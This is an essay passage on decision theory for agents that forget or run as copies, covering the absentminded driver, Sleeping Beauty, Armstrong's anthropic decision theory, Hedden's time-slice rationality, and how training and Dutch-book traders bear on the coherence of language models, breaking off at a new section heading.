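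So no ranking works. You can't say how good it is for you to get vaccine A without knowing what the other copy gets.

Copies can also affect each other physically. A commenter on Dai's post gives an example with an agent that forgets its first choice, but it also works with two copies. Each copy presses either X, which pays $100 with probability q, or Y, which pays $150 with probability q but can pay only once in total. If both press X, they get 200q on average. If both press Y, they get 150 × (1 − (1−q)²) = 300q − 150q². Y is therefore better when q is below 2/3, and X when q is above 2/3. But by independence, anyone who prefers $150 to $100 should prefer a q chance of $150 to a q chance of $100, whatever q is.

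### Utilities for whole worlds

Both puzzles disappear if we assign utilities to the combined outcome for both copies instead of the outcome for one of them. In the vaccine game, the outcomes are then "both get A", "both get B" and "one of each". Pressing C leads to the best of these, and preferring C doesn't violate independence. With buttons X and Y, we can compare the total payouts. If q is 0.9, pressing X twice gives an 81% chance of $200 and an 18% chance of $100, for an average of $180. Pressing Y twice gives a 99% chance of $150, for an average of $148.50. An expected utility maximizer who cares about money can consistently prefer the first lottery.

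Dai considers this solution in the original post and observes that it makes the probability of being the original irrelevant to the decision, because pressing a button has the same consequences for the world as a whole whichever copy you are. Dai concludes that such probabilities need an "instrumental meaning" in some extended decision theory, and that until they have one, it isn't clear what people disagree about when they argue over Sleeping Beauty.

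The commenter cousin_it didn't see what was puzzling, and offered a version in which two people sit in separate rooms with buttons marked "1", "2" and "my room number". Each gets $100 if they press buttons that correspond to different numbers. They don't know their room numbers but know that the numbers differ, so they should obviously both press "my room number". Dai replied that this supports the original point, because the reasoning doesn't involve the probability of being in either room.

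Another commenter's argument helps to explain when these probabilities are useful. Two copies with three buttons each can press nine combinations of buttons. A utility function over whole worlds can give each combination its own number. But if we value what happens to each copy separately and then average over which copy we might be, the value of a combination has to be

½v(what the original gets) + ½v(what the clone gets).

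This works when the results for each copy add up, as Beauty's winnings do in ordinary bets, but it can't represent the goal in the vaccine game. Any such formula gives the two rows with matching vaccines the same combined value as the two rows with different vaccines, v(A) + v(B). In the table, the matching rows have a combined value of 1 and the different rows have a combined value of 2.

Probabilities of location are also useful in CDT, even with utilities for whole worlds. Suppose a copy expects the other to press C. Pressing A would then give them one dose of each vaccine if it is the original, but two doses of vaccine A if it is the clone. So pressing A is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾, while pressing C is worth 1. Any uncertainty about which copy it is would lead to the same choice here. In other cases the exact probability matters, and thirding makes the CDT calculation agree with the best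 plan. But finding the best plan doesn't require a probability of location.

Years later, Dai suggested that the vaccine game is more an argument against CDT than against independence. Under EDT, pressing C is evidence that the other copy presses it too, so you expect one of you to get A and the other B. That isn't a gamble between the results of pressing A and pressing B. Dai was unsure how to apply CDT here, but thought that under CDT pressing C just gives you a 50% chance of each vaccine, and preferring that to either vaccine for certain would violate independence. This seems too harsh on CDT, because a CDT agent can also care about whole worlds, as in the calculation above.

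Using whole worlds works only if the agent can state its goal without mentioning which copy it is. Dai's updateless decision theory avoids reference to "here" and "me". But people seem to care about where they are in the world, and Dai came to doubt that such values translate easily into values about the world as a whole.

### Why copies may want to toss coins

In cousin_it's game, the button marked "my room number" lets two people follow the same instruction and still do different things. Without it, only the two buttons in the tree remain. Any fixed instruction makes both copies press the same button, so they get nothing. If each copy tosses its own coin, they press different buttons half the time and get $50 on average.

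This looks like another violation of independence. An agent that satisfies the axiom never strictly prefers a coin toss between two options to both of the options themselves, yet here tossing a coin beats always pressing 1 and always pressing 2. To see why this is consistent with the axiom, compare the probabilities of the outcomes:

| Plan | Both press 1 | Both press 2 | Different buttons | Average payoff |
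|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always press 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Always press 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | $0 |
| Toss one coin before copying, and both obey it | ½ | ½ | 0 | $0 |
| Each copy tosses its own coin | ¼ | ¼ | ½ | $50 |

A single toss before copying is a mixture of the two fixed plans, and it is worth no more than they are, as independence requires. Separate tosses are not a mixture of those plans, because they can lead the copies to press different buttons, which neither fixed plan does.

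An agent with perfect recall can toss all its coins in advance or toss each one as needed, and the choice makes no difference. This is Kuhn's theorem, which Heymann and colleagues prove for games without a fixed order of play. In the button game, the choice between these two methods makes a difference of $50.

In general, the expected utility of a plan is

Σ u(z) · c(z) · (the product of the plan's probabilities for each act in z),

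where the sum runs over the possible courses of events z, u(z) is the utility of z, and c(z) is the probability of the chance events it involves. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities of courses of events, just as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem says. But if two acts in the same course of events follow the same instruction, a change to the instruction changes both of their probabilities, and these multiply. So expected utility needn't be linear in the probabilities of acts. In the button game it is 200p(1−p), assuming that utility is money, and this curve peaks at p = ½.

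Isbell showed that randomizing can be strictly better than every fixed plan only if the agent is absentminded. Piccione and Rubinstein prove this as their Proposition 1. If an agent is not absentminded, no information set occurs twice in one run. When we vary such an agent's plan at only one information set, the plan's expected utility is a constant plus a weighted average of one number for each act available there. A weighted average can't be higher than its highest term, so the agent can always take the act with the highest number without lowering its expected utility. It can do the same at every other information set until its whole plan is fixed.

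An absentminded agent can take two different acts at the same information set along a single path through the tree. Suppose one such path has a utility of 1 and all other paths have a utility of 0. No fixed plan follows that path, but a plan that gives every act a positive probability sometimes does.

We can check this by painting one copy's room red and the other's blue. Let p be the probability of pressing 1 in the red room and q the probability of pressing 1 in the blue room. The average payoff is then

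100 × [p(1−q) + (1−p)q].

For any given q, this is a straight line in p, so either p = 0 or p = 1 is at least as good as anything in between. The best plans are to press 1 in one room and 2 in the other, which earns $100 every time.

Tewolde and colleagues give a practical example, in which a company installs a program that recommends content on many people's phones. The phones can't stay in constant contact with the company, and it wants to find out over the next day what people like. With a fixed plan, every phone shows the same content and the company learns very little, so the program should randomize. (If each phone had its own serial number, a fixed rule based on that number could work too.)

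A copy watched on its own could easily seem to violate independence. Before the copying, the program should be willing to pay up to $50 to give each copy a coin, which looks like paying to choose at random between two worthless options. An agent that preferred a toss for its own sake would want to toss again as soon as the coin had landed, and a trader could charge it for each new toss. The copies don't want to toss again, because when a copy's toss selects button 1, the other copy still has a ½ chance of pressing 2. Pressing 1 is therefore worth $50, and a second toss can't improve on that.

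Multiplying probabilities does make planning harder. Efficient algorithms can find a best plan for a single agent with perfect recall. Tewolde and colleagues prove that with imperfect recall the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all cases efficiently, even if the agent has only one information set and no path is longer than three moves. So a large group of copies may fail to find the plan that maximizes their utility function.

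### Twins and predictors

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether the approach used for exact copies also works for people who merely resemble the agent, or for machines that predict what it will do.

They start with Newcomb's problem, a test case for decision theories. You can take a closed box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. CDT normally recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is in them. EDT recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so almost always get the million.

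But suppose the predictor works by simulating you. You and the simulation are then two copies that can't tell which is which. If you are the simulation, taking only the closed box causes the predictor to put $1 million in it. If you are the real person, it costs you $1,000. Assuming that the simulation wants the real person to get the money, CDT now favors taking only the closed box, by

½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500.

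The approach also works for a predictor that is right only 75% of the time. We can imagine that it tosses a coin, simulates you after tails, and decides at random whether to fill the box after heads. This has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, with one decision after heads and two after tails. Under thirding, you have a 1/3 chance of being the simulation, so the advantage of taking only the closed box is

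⅓ × 1,000,000 − ⅔ × 1,000 ≈ $332,667.

Judged in advance, taking only the closed box is worth $750,000 and taking both is worth $251,000. The difference is $499,000, which is 1.5 times the advantage calculated using CDT, because you make 1.5 decisions on average.

In a harder example from Cooper and colleagues, Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying against the other. Theodora decides twice, and a drug makes her forget the first decision. She counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea cares only about her own payoff. She gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only Theodora cooperates and 0 if only Dorothea does.

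The twins think alike, but not exactly alike. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate each time with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

For example, if Dorothea is certain to cooperate, Theodora cooperates only five times out of six. Dorothea's expected payoff, judged in advance, is 2(1−p) + 3F(p)².

No single copy of Dorothea would behave like this, but three could. Theodora behaves exactly as if she simulated Dorothea three times at each waking, then did what the majority of the simulations did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. Dorothea can therefore treat herself as one of seven copies: three simulations at each of Theodora's two wakings, plus herself. Under CDT with thirding, the advantage of cooperating is

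(6/7) × 4F(p)p(1−p) − (1/7) × 2.

If she is one of the simulations, cooperating makes it more likely that Theodora cooperates, which is worth 3 to Dorothea if it happens at both wakings. If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. She sticks to a plan if this formula gives her no reason to change it:

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Payoff judged in advance | Does she stick to it? |
|---|---|---|
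| 0 | 2.08 | yes |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 | yes |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 | yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | no |

She sticks to the best plan, but she would also stick to the worst one, as in the driver example with payoffs of 1, 0 and 2.

Cooper and colleagues prove that a finite number of simulations can exactly reproduce the other party's behavior if its probabilities can be written as polynomials in the agent's own, with no negative coefficients. If the other party's behavior merely depends continuously on the agent's plan, so that small changes in the plan never cause sudden jumps in the behavior, adding more simulations can approximate it as closely as desired. If this dependence also has a well-defined slope everywhere, there are beliefs under which CDT accepts the best plan without approximation.

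They illustrate this with a version in which Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random 20% of the time, and F(p) is √(0.8p + 0.1), which is not a polynomial. The best plan is to try to cooperate every time, which is worth 2.9. To check that CDT accepts this plan, they only need to model how Theodora would respond to a small change in it, and one simulation per waking is enough for that. Dorothea has a 1/3 chance of being herself, where trying to cooperate loses her 1.6 on average, and a 2/3 chance of being a simulation, where it gains her 1.2. She therefore expects to gain about 0.27 from trying to cooperate, so she sticks to the plan.

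It is unclear whether Dorothea should believe that she might be a simulation in Theodora's head, since Theodora isn't running any. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might reasonably identify with anything that is sure to act as it does. But the exact probabilities are hard to take literally. If we add a fourth simulation at each waking and have Theodora ignore it, Dorothea's probability of being herself falls from 1/7 to 1/9. Dorothea's choices stay the same, though, because the extra simulations don't affect what Theodora does. The probabilities seem to be weights that make the CDT calculation give the right answer, which is close to the instrumental meaning Dai was looking for.

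### Where no belief about location helps

The method works only if the copies can randomize separately. Suppose you can pay $1 to take one of two boxes. A predictor has simulated you and put $3 in the box that the simulation didn't take, or in a random box if it took neither. If you and the simulation can toss separate coins, the best plan is to pick a box at random, for an average gain of ½ × 3 − 1 = $0.50. If your coins always land the same way, you can never find the $3, so the best plan is to take neither box. But if you expect to follow this plan, the $3 is equally likely to be in either box, so according to CDT, taking one is worth $0.50. The possibility that you are the simulation doesn't change this, because if the real you takes neither box, it doesn't matter what the simulation does.

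Cooper and colleagues also show that the method can fail when the other party's behavior depends discontinuously on the agent's plan. In their example, an agent receives a bottle of wine. The day before, a perfect predictor poisoned the wine if there was any chance, however small, that the agent would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100, and not drinking 0, so the best plan is never to drink.

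An agent that expects to follow this plan knows that the wine is safe. If it is the real agent, it would gain 1 by drinking. If it is part of the prediction, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink. So as long as it thinks it might be the real agent, it should drink according to CDT. Cooper and colleagues prove that this happens under any theory of self-locating belief that meets two conditions. The theory must give the agent some probability of being the real agent, in which case the real agent's act depends on its choice, and it must give zero probability to situations that never arise under the agent's plan.

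Changing the plan doesn't help the agent, because if it expected to drink even occasionally, it would know the wine was poisoned and not drink it. An agent that chooses a whole plan in advance avoids this problem. It never drinks, because drinking with probability p is worth −100p.

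## Whether copies and later selves owe each other consistency

Copies that share a goal can treat their choices as parts of one plan and judge that plan by one utility function. If each copy cares only about itself, they have no common utility function, even if they are identical and come from an agent that cared about both.

### Keeping 3 or giving 5

Suppose an agent is about to split into two copies. It cares about both equally and wants them to have as much money as possible between them. After the split, each copy can keep $3 or hand $5 to the other, without seeing what the other does. Assume that utility is money. The table shows what one copy gets, followed by the total for both:

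| | The other keeps | The other gives |
|---|---|---|
| This copy keeps | $3, total $6 | $8, total $8 |
| This copy gives | $0, total $8 | $5, total $10 |

Each gift adds $2 to the total, so the original agent wants both copies to give. But each copy cares only about its own money, and it gets $3 more by keeping, whatever the other does. If the copies follow causal decision theory, they both keep, and the total is $6 instead of $10. The original would therefore pay up to $4 to commit both copies to giving.

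Copies that follow EDT would give anyway, as in the earlier choice between taking 1 and giving 3, but only because they face the same choice, which makes each copy's decision evidence about the other's. Suppose instead that only the copy in a red room gets to choose, and that it knows this. If it gives, it ends up with nothing, and the other copy has no choice for its own to be evidence about. It therefore keeps the $3 under both theories. The original would have preferred that the other copy get $5, and would have paid up to $2 to ensure this.

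### What "me" refers to

This is the same kind of conflict that Strotz described. Strotz's consumer always weights satisfaction by its distance from now, but "now" keeps moving. A copy can follow the same rule as the original, "look after me", while "me" refers to someone new. The original applies the rule to both futures before the split, but each copy then applies it only to its own.

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares such copies to two nationalists in different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". They describe their preferences in the same words but disagree about which states of the world are better.

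The original ranks lotteries by the expected total, and each copy ranks them by the expected amount for itself. These three rankings differ, but each can satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity.

A trader can still exploit the difference. Before the split, the trader charges the original $1 for a contract that makes both copies give. After the split, the trader offers each copy a release from the contract for $2. A released copy keeps $3 that it would otherwise have lost, so it gains $1 by accepting, whatever the other copy does. Both accept, and each is left with $1. Counting the original's dollar, the trades reduce their combined $6 to $1, which the original and both copies consider worse than not trading. An original that foresaw the second offer would refuse the contract unless it ruled out releases.

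A commenter on the forum post *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* argues that selfish copies are incoherent. If the process destroyed one of the two copies, it would amount to ordinary transport, and the original would care about whichever copy was left. So if both survive, the commenter argues, it seems incoherent for the original not to care about both, or for the copies not to care about each other. The argument is fairly convincing for the original, but for the copies it relies on the assumption that they must inherit the original's preferences, which a selfish copy would deny.

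### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Armstrong tries to work out what copies should do without first deciding how likely each is to be in a given position. His anthropic decision theory relies only on things that thirders and halfers both accept, such as the chances of the coin toss, the agent's preferences, and the fact that identical copies make the same decision.

The main example is a bet for Sleeping Beauty. Each time she wakes, a machine offers her a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday, Beauty considers what price x her later selves should be willing to pay, knowing that they will buy one ticket after heads and two after tails. If she cares about their total winnings, a rule of buying at that price is worth

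½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − (3/2)x,

so she wants them to buy at any price below £2/3. If she treats her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people and cares about their average winnings, the rule is worth

½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x,

and they should pay no more than 50 pence. At a price of 60 pence, buying raises the expected total by 10 pence and lowers the expected average by the same amount.

These prices look like the odds of a thirder and a halfer, but Beauty reached them without either belief. Armstrong concludes that the Dutch book arguments about her beliefs depend on a hidden assumption about how much her selves value each other. A Beauty who refuses the ticket at 60 pence may care about the average, and by that standard she has made no mistake. An observer would also have to know what she cares about to infer her beliefs from her prices.

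Caring about the average has an odd consequence. Suppose Beauty also includes n other people in the average. The highest price she should pay is then

2(1 + n) / (4 + 3n),

which is 50 pence if n is 0, 57 pence if n is 1 and 65 pence if n is 10. The price approaches £2/3 as n grows, although the other people have nothing to do with the bet. Armstrong points out that one form of halving has a similar problem, because its probabilities depend on which observers the agent counts as belonging to its own group.

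Beauty's selves can carry out her Sunday plan because, in Armstrong's theory, an agent can commit itself to a future decision, unless the later self has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. Selfish copies have different preferences, so Armstrong needs another principle for them. Under this principle, two groups of copies that face the same choices should choose alike if every combination of choices that can actually occur has the same utility for the members of both groups.

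We can apply this to the choice between keeping $3 and giving $5:

| | Value to a copy that cares about itself | Value to a copy that cares about the average |
|---|---|---|
| Both give | 5 | 5 |
| Both keep | 3 | 3 |
| It keeps and the other gives | 8 | 4 |
| It gives and the other keeps | 0 | 4 |

Identical copies that don't randomize always make the same choice, so the outcomes in the last two rows can't occur. In the other rows, the two columns match. A copy that cares about the average should give, so by Armstrong's principle a selfish copy should give too.

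A follower of CDT will object that the last two rows make keeping attractive. If the other copy gives, this one gets $8 by keeping instead of $5 by giving, and the fact that identical copies never end up in those rows doesn't change what its own act would cause. Armstrong acknowledges that the principle seems to bring in EDT, and replies that selfish agents could regard it as a deal, because each would want everyone to follow it. That gives them a reason to make the deal, but it is less clear that it gives a CDT copy a reason to honor it once that copy exists and can't affect the other's choice.

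"Selfish" is also ambiguous. Suppose that tails creates two copies, called Beauty and Snow White, while heads creates only one of them at random. Armstrong distinguishes copies that care about one particular body from copies that care about whoever has their mind, as long as there is only one such person. The table shows what a ticket at price x is worth from Beauty's point of view:

| | Chance | Cares about her body | Cares about her mind |
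|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | ¼ | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | ¼ | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | ½ | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price | | £2/3 | £1/2 |

In both cases, Beauty doesn't care what Snow White wins after tails, but the two versions of selfishness lead to different prices. Armstrong suspects that selfishness isn't a stable concept, and that agents who could redefine it for themselves would want to.

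The full theory also covers agents that aren't identical. Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on which combinations of choices two agents can make. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. In the example, "we will choose the same" is self-confirming because copies who believe it each compare $5 for giving with $3 for keeping, so both give. If they instead believe "we will choose differently", each compares $8 for keeping with nothing for giving, so both keep and the belief turns out false. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximizes expected utility given that linking.

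The belief that the two choices are independent passes the same test, since copies who hold it both keep. Armstrong notes that CDT can be described as adopting such a linking, so his theory doesn't prove that CDT copies are making a mistake. He presents it as a practical way to obtain certain gains, not as the ideal theory of rational choice, and observes that a common ancestor of two agents would want both to have every disposition to cooperate that they could. Agents in different positions must also agree on how to divide the gains. The copy in the red room would gain nothing from a deal, because the other copy has nothing to offer it.

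### A married couple and a bookie

Two CDT copies get $3 each when they could have had $5 each, but it isn't obvious that either chose irrationally. The philosopher David Christensen raised this problem for Dutch books in 1991 with the example of a married couple. Suppose the wife is 70% sure that a flight will be late and the husband is 40% sure. A bookie sells the wife a ticket for 65 cents that pays $1 if the flight is late, and buys an identical ticket from the husband for 45 cents. Each expects to gain 5 cents, but together they lose 20 cents whether or not the flight is late.

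The wife and husband may have different evidence about the flight, so nobody would conclude that either one's beliefs are irrational, or that marriage obliges them to agree. Christensen used the case to question Dutch books spread over time. The forgetful spaghetti diner is 99% sure at dinner and 10% sure afterwards, and a bookie profits from that gap in the same way as from the couple's disagreement. If the couple's loss doesn't show that one of them is irrational, a further assumption is needed to conclude that the diner is.

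A shared loss can come from a difference in beliefs or in desires. The couple have different beliefs but may want the same thing for their household, while the copies in the example want different things despite agreeing about all the facts. The loss doesn't show which party, if any, should change in either case.

### Can a sequence of choices be irrational?

In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) goes further than Christensen, arguing that sequences of choices can't be rational or irrational at all. He calls a sequence tragic if, at every moment, the agent would rather have performed some other available sequence. He describes many kinds of preferences that lead people into such sequences one step at a time, including cyclic and incomplete preferences.

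One of these cases, from Tom Dougherty, involves forgetting. A patient has either four hours of painful surgery on Tuesday and one on Thursday, or no surgery on Tuesday and three hours on Thursday. A coin toss has settled which. On Wednesday, a drug makes the patient forget whether Tuesday's surgery took place. The patient cares only about pain still to come and dislikes risk, so they will accept slightly more pain on average to narrow the range of what might happen. A doctor offers one pill on Monday and another on Wednesday, and both change the length of Thursday's surgery:

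| Pain still to come | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, no pill | 5 h | 3 h |
| Monday, with the first pill | 4 h 31 min | 3 h 31 min |
| Wednesday, after the first pill | 31 min | 3 h 31 min |
| Wednesday, with the second pill too | 1 h 1 min | 3 h 1 min |

Each pill narrows the range of pain the patient might still face, so the patient takes both. Without them, Thursday's surgery would have lasted one hour after heads and three after tails. Together, the pills add a minute of pain however the coin lands. The patient can be an expected utility maximizer on both days, because a utility function that counts each further hour of pain as worse than the last would lead to these choices. But that function covers Tuesday's surgery on Monday and no longer does on Wednesday, because what is "still to come" depends on the day, just as who "me" refers to depends on the speaker.

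Hedden compares the patient's Monday and Wednesday selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, whom people don't usually accuse of acting irrationally as a group.

The argument for treating one person's selves this way depends on what counts as an option. Suppose a hiker could cross a swollen creek but seriously doubts that she can. It would be strange to call her irrational for looking for another way across, even if crossing there would have been best. Hedden concludes that people's options must be things they can do and believe they can do, and must depend only on their present beliefs and desires. According to Hedden, only decisions someone can make right now meet these conditions. The decision to *try* to take one pill on Monday and another on Wednesday is therefore an option, but actually taking both is not. If so, it is a category mistake to say that the patient ought not to have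 performed the sequence. We can only assess each decision separately, and each was reasonable when the patient made it.

Hedden suggests that cyclic preferences may still be irrational, for a reason unrelated to trading. Suppose you prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Your reasons can't support all three preferences, because if you have more reason to want A than B, and B than C, you can't have more reason to want C than A. On this view, a loss over time is at most a symptom of irrational preferences, and people whose preferences are fine can also lose. The argument applies to each copy regardless of what the others do.

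### The self at a single moment

The same view applies to beliefs. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues that what you ought to believe now doesn't directly depend on what you believe at other times, and that you should treat your beliefs about your own past or future opinions the same way as your beliefs about other people's opinions.

In one argument for this, a machine in New York scans a woman, vaporizes her, and creates exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she has survived as one of them, both or neither. Hedden argues that we don't need to settle this to know what the Los Angeles duplicate ought to believe, because only her present evidence matters. But Conditionalization ties your beliefs to those of your earlier self, so it applies to the duplicate only if she is the same person as the woman in New York.

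On Hedden's view, some people who change their minds are still irrational. A physicist who switches to a new interpretation of quantum mechanics every few hours, with no new evidence, is irrational because only one set of beliefs was rational on that evidence. But the spaghetti diner loses evidence along with the memory, so they ought to be only 10% sure after forgetting. Briggs counted this drop in confidence as incoherence over time, though sometimes unavoidable, while Hedden doesn't consider it a fault at all.

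Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, compares Hedden's reasoning to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. The arrow moves over time even though it doesn't change position at any single instant. Similarly, a person can violate the command "Don't move!" only over a stretch of time. Podgorski accepts that your present mental state may determine what you ought to believe now. But reasoning takes time, and we can ask whether a whole process of reasoning was rational. A bolt of lightning could rearrange someone's beliefs exactly as conditionalization requires without that person reasoning.

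If rationality also governs processes, it needs no theory of personal identity. It only needs one mental state to cause the next in the right way, which can happen between the woman in New York and her duplicates. Other critics make a related point about plans. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends a requirement to fill in plans made only in outline. A reviewer of Hedden's later book, *Reasons Without Persons*, observes that earning a degree takes years and some stable commitment to a subject.

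These objections help least in cases of copying and complete memory loss. The woman in New York may have begun a train of thought that both duplicates finish, but after the copying neither duplicate's thoughts cause the other's. A complete memory wipe likewise breaks the causal connection between an earlier self's thoughts and a later self's. Norms for mental processes can therefore require an agent to reason well from what it remembers without requiring the two copies to match each other or the diner to stand by a forgotten belief.

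The number of agents may also be unclear. Hedden, in *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, notes that contradictory beliefs are irrational in one agent but not when split between two, and argues that there are vastly more agents than we tend to think. If a thousand copies of a program give conflicting answers, the conflict looks irrational if the program is one agent, but like ordinary disagreement if each copy is an agent. Perhaps both descriptions are correct, in which case anyone making a coherence argument would have to specify whether its conclusion is about the program or the copy.

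### Who has a reason to prevent the loss

An agent that foresees a loss and can prevent it has a reason, at that moment, to do so. This is the best reply to Hedden, and it doesn't require showing that a sequence of choices can be irrational. Before the split, the original agent prefers $10 to $6. If it can bind its copies for $1, it should, because that leaves $9. Failing to do so would be a mistake by its own standards at that time.

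Hedden agrees that a person who can bind their later selves, and knows it, won't perform a tragic sequence if they are rational. He adds that prisoners who could talk and decide together what to do would cooperate. So could the copies: each would pay up to $2 for an enforceable agreement that both give, because it would then get $5 instead of $3. The dispute is therefore about agents that can't bind themselves or don't know that they can. Hedden's example, originally from Derek Parfit, is a Russian nobleman who at 20 wants to give $50,000 to left-wing causes but at 60 will want to give the same sum to right-wing causes. If he decides at 20 to give now and not later, wrongly believing he will stick to this, he will change his mind at 60 and the two donations will cancel out. Both decisions are rational given what he believes and wants when he makes them.

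Gustafsson replies to Hedden that the selves in a money pump want the same thing and know what the earlier ones did. This reply is also limited, because selfish copies want different things and forgetful selves don't know what the earlier ones did.

Forgetting also limits which selves can bind the others. Armstrong points out that on Sunday Beauty can commit both of her later selves, but that her Monday self can't bind her Tuesday self just by making a resolution, since her Tuesday self won't remember it. Her Monday self would need something outside her memory, such as money held by a third party.

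In some versions of the problem there is no Sunday self, because the experiment creates the copies from nothing. Armstrong argues that they should still choose as if an original had planned for them. Suppose a drug had erased Beauty's memories from before the experiment, and someone offered to restore them for a fee while she decided about the ticket. It seems she shouldn't pay, because nothing in those memories would affect the decision. The argument is plausible for copies with a shared goal but weaker for selfish copies, because without an original there may never have been anyone who cared about both copies.

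### What each side needs from the coherence argument

The coherence argument about AI starts from the premise that violating an axiom exposes an agent to guaranteed loss. Hedden can accept this premise, since it concerns what happens to the agent and not whether the agent is rational. But Hedden rejects the inference from the loss to a fault in the agent's preferences. Philosophers who use money pumps to show that preferences are irrational need that inference, so they need a principle that makes each self responsible for what all the selves do together.

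The prediction about AI doesn't need such a principle, but it does need the premise that capable systems will avoid these losses. Anyone who defends this premise by saying that capable systems will be rational still has to answer Hedden, because each self might be rational while the group loses. Someone who instead argues that capable systems will foresee the losses and bind themselves to avoid them doesn't have that problem, but must explain who cares about the total and has the power to control the copies.

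Even then, binding changes the copies' behavior but not their preferences. If the original makes both copies give, the pair acts like a single agent that maximizes the total, but each copy would still pay up to $3 to get out of the arrangement.

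## What training and self-modification would push AI systems towards

A system that forgets, or runs as many copies, can suffer a loss that no single part of it has a reason to prevent. The coherence argument for AI systems depends on something removing such losses anyway. In Omohundro's version, competitors exploit the losses, selection eliminates them, or the system rewrites itself to avoid them. Most selection of AI systems happens in training.

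Language models fit the theory of imperfect recall fairly well. One set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, serves many conversations at once. Unless somebody adds a shared memory, the copy in one conversation has no information about the others. Some other systems are designed to forget. Tewolde and colleagues mention a driving assistant that takes over when the human makes a serious mistake and has to judge how good the driver is, but is not allowed to store information about them. *Imperfect-Recall Games* reports that the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em relied on simplified versions of the game in which players forget unimportant details, which left room for a more detailed model of the present situation.

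### Traders in separate conversations

A trader who wants to exploit a language model can put related questions to copies that don't know about each other. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much such a trader could make. They showed fifteen models 60 days of returns on unnamed stocks and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. Each question went to a new session with no access to the others. Andrews and Sarkar then treated each answer as the price of a ticket and calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee. (Nobody placed any actual bets.)

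In one especially incoherent case, a model gave probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighboring ranges, but 81.67% to the two combined. A trader could buy a third of a $1 ticket on each narrow range for 26.11 cents in total and sell a third of a ticket on the combined range for 27.22 cents. They would keep 1.11 cents whatever the stock did.

The guaranteed profit averaged about 0.2 cents per dollar of tickets against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The other models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in between. When GPT-OSS-120B got all fourteen questions about a stock in one query, the profit almost disappeared.

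A shared memory would therefore probably help, but forgetting is only part of the explanation. Every copy saw the same 60 returns, so a good enough forecaster would give matching answers without knowing what the other copies had said. The spaghetti diner couldn't do that because they had forgotten a fact.

The operator can also stop the trader from profiting without making the forecasts coherent. Suppose the model buys tickets only at 1.2 cents below its stated probability and sells them only at 1.2 cents above. The trader in the example now pays an extra 1.2 cents per dollar of tickets, which is more than the 1.11 cents they would have made. The model doesn't trade at prices between these two, much like an agent that follows Wentworth's rule of sticking with what it has. Once traders can't profit from exploiting the model, they have no reason to put further pressure on it, even if its forecasts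 still contradict each other.

### Training the driver

Training usually improves a system in small steps. A gradient method calculates how the average reward would change if each weight went up slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that raises the reward fastest.

Suppose a single weight sets the absent-minded driver's probability p of continuing, and he gets his payoff at the end of each drive. His average reward is 4p − 3p², with a slope of 4 − 6p. Suppose also that training starts at p = 4/9, the only dynamically consistent plan, which he would settle on if he recalculated the rest of the drive at every exit. The slope there is 4/3, so training raises p. If each step changes p by a tenth of the slope, p goes from 0.44 to 0.58, 0.63 and 0.65, and approaches 2/3, the plan with the highest average reward.

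The trainers don't need to know the formula. A standard method lets the system act, then makes every action it took more likely, in proportion to the reward for the whole episode. Rare actions get a larger adjustment:

| Drive | Probability | Reward | Adjustment to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves at the first exit | 1 − p | 0 | 0 |
| Continues, then leaves | p(1 − p) | 4 | 4 × (1/p − 1/(1 − p)) |
| Continues twice | p² | 1 | 1 × (1/p + 1/p) |

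The adjustments, weighted by the probability of each drive, add up to (4 − 8p) + 2p = 4 − 6p, which is the slope of the plan's value. The driver never needs a belief about which exit he is at. Each exit counts as often as he reaches it, as under thirding.

This result assumes that the same weight sets the probability of continuing at both exits. If each exit had its own weight, with probabilities p and q of continuing, the average reward would be 4p − 3pq. Training would then raise p to 1 and lower q to 0, and the driver would get home every time. But he could only use the right weight at each exit if he could tell the exits apart, in which case he would no longer be absentminded.

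How the trainers assign rewards also matters. For example, the two copies that can each keep $3 or give the other copy $5 might share one set of weights.

- If the trainers reward every choice according to the copies' total, each gift adds $2, and the copies learn to give.
- If they reward each copy's choice according to that copy's own money, giving costs it $3 whatever the other does, and the copies learn to keep.
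- If they compare whole sets of weights and select the one whose copies earn the most on average, giving wins again. Two copies that give get $5 each, and two that keep get $3 each.

The second and third methods both score a copy by its own money, but one produces the choice CDT recommends to a selfish copy, and the other produces the choice EDT recommends. So knowing that a system was trained on "selfish" rewards isn't enough to predict how its copies will treat each other.

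### Where training stops

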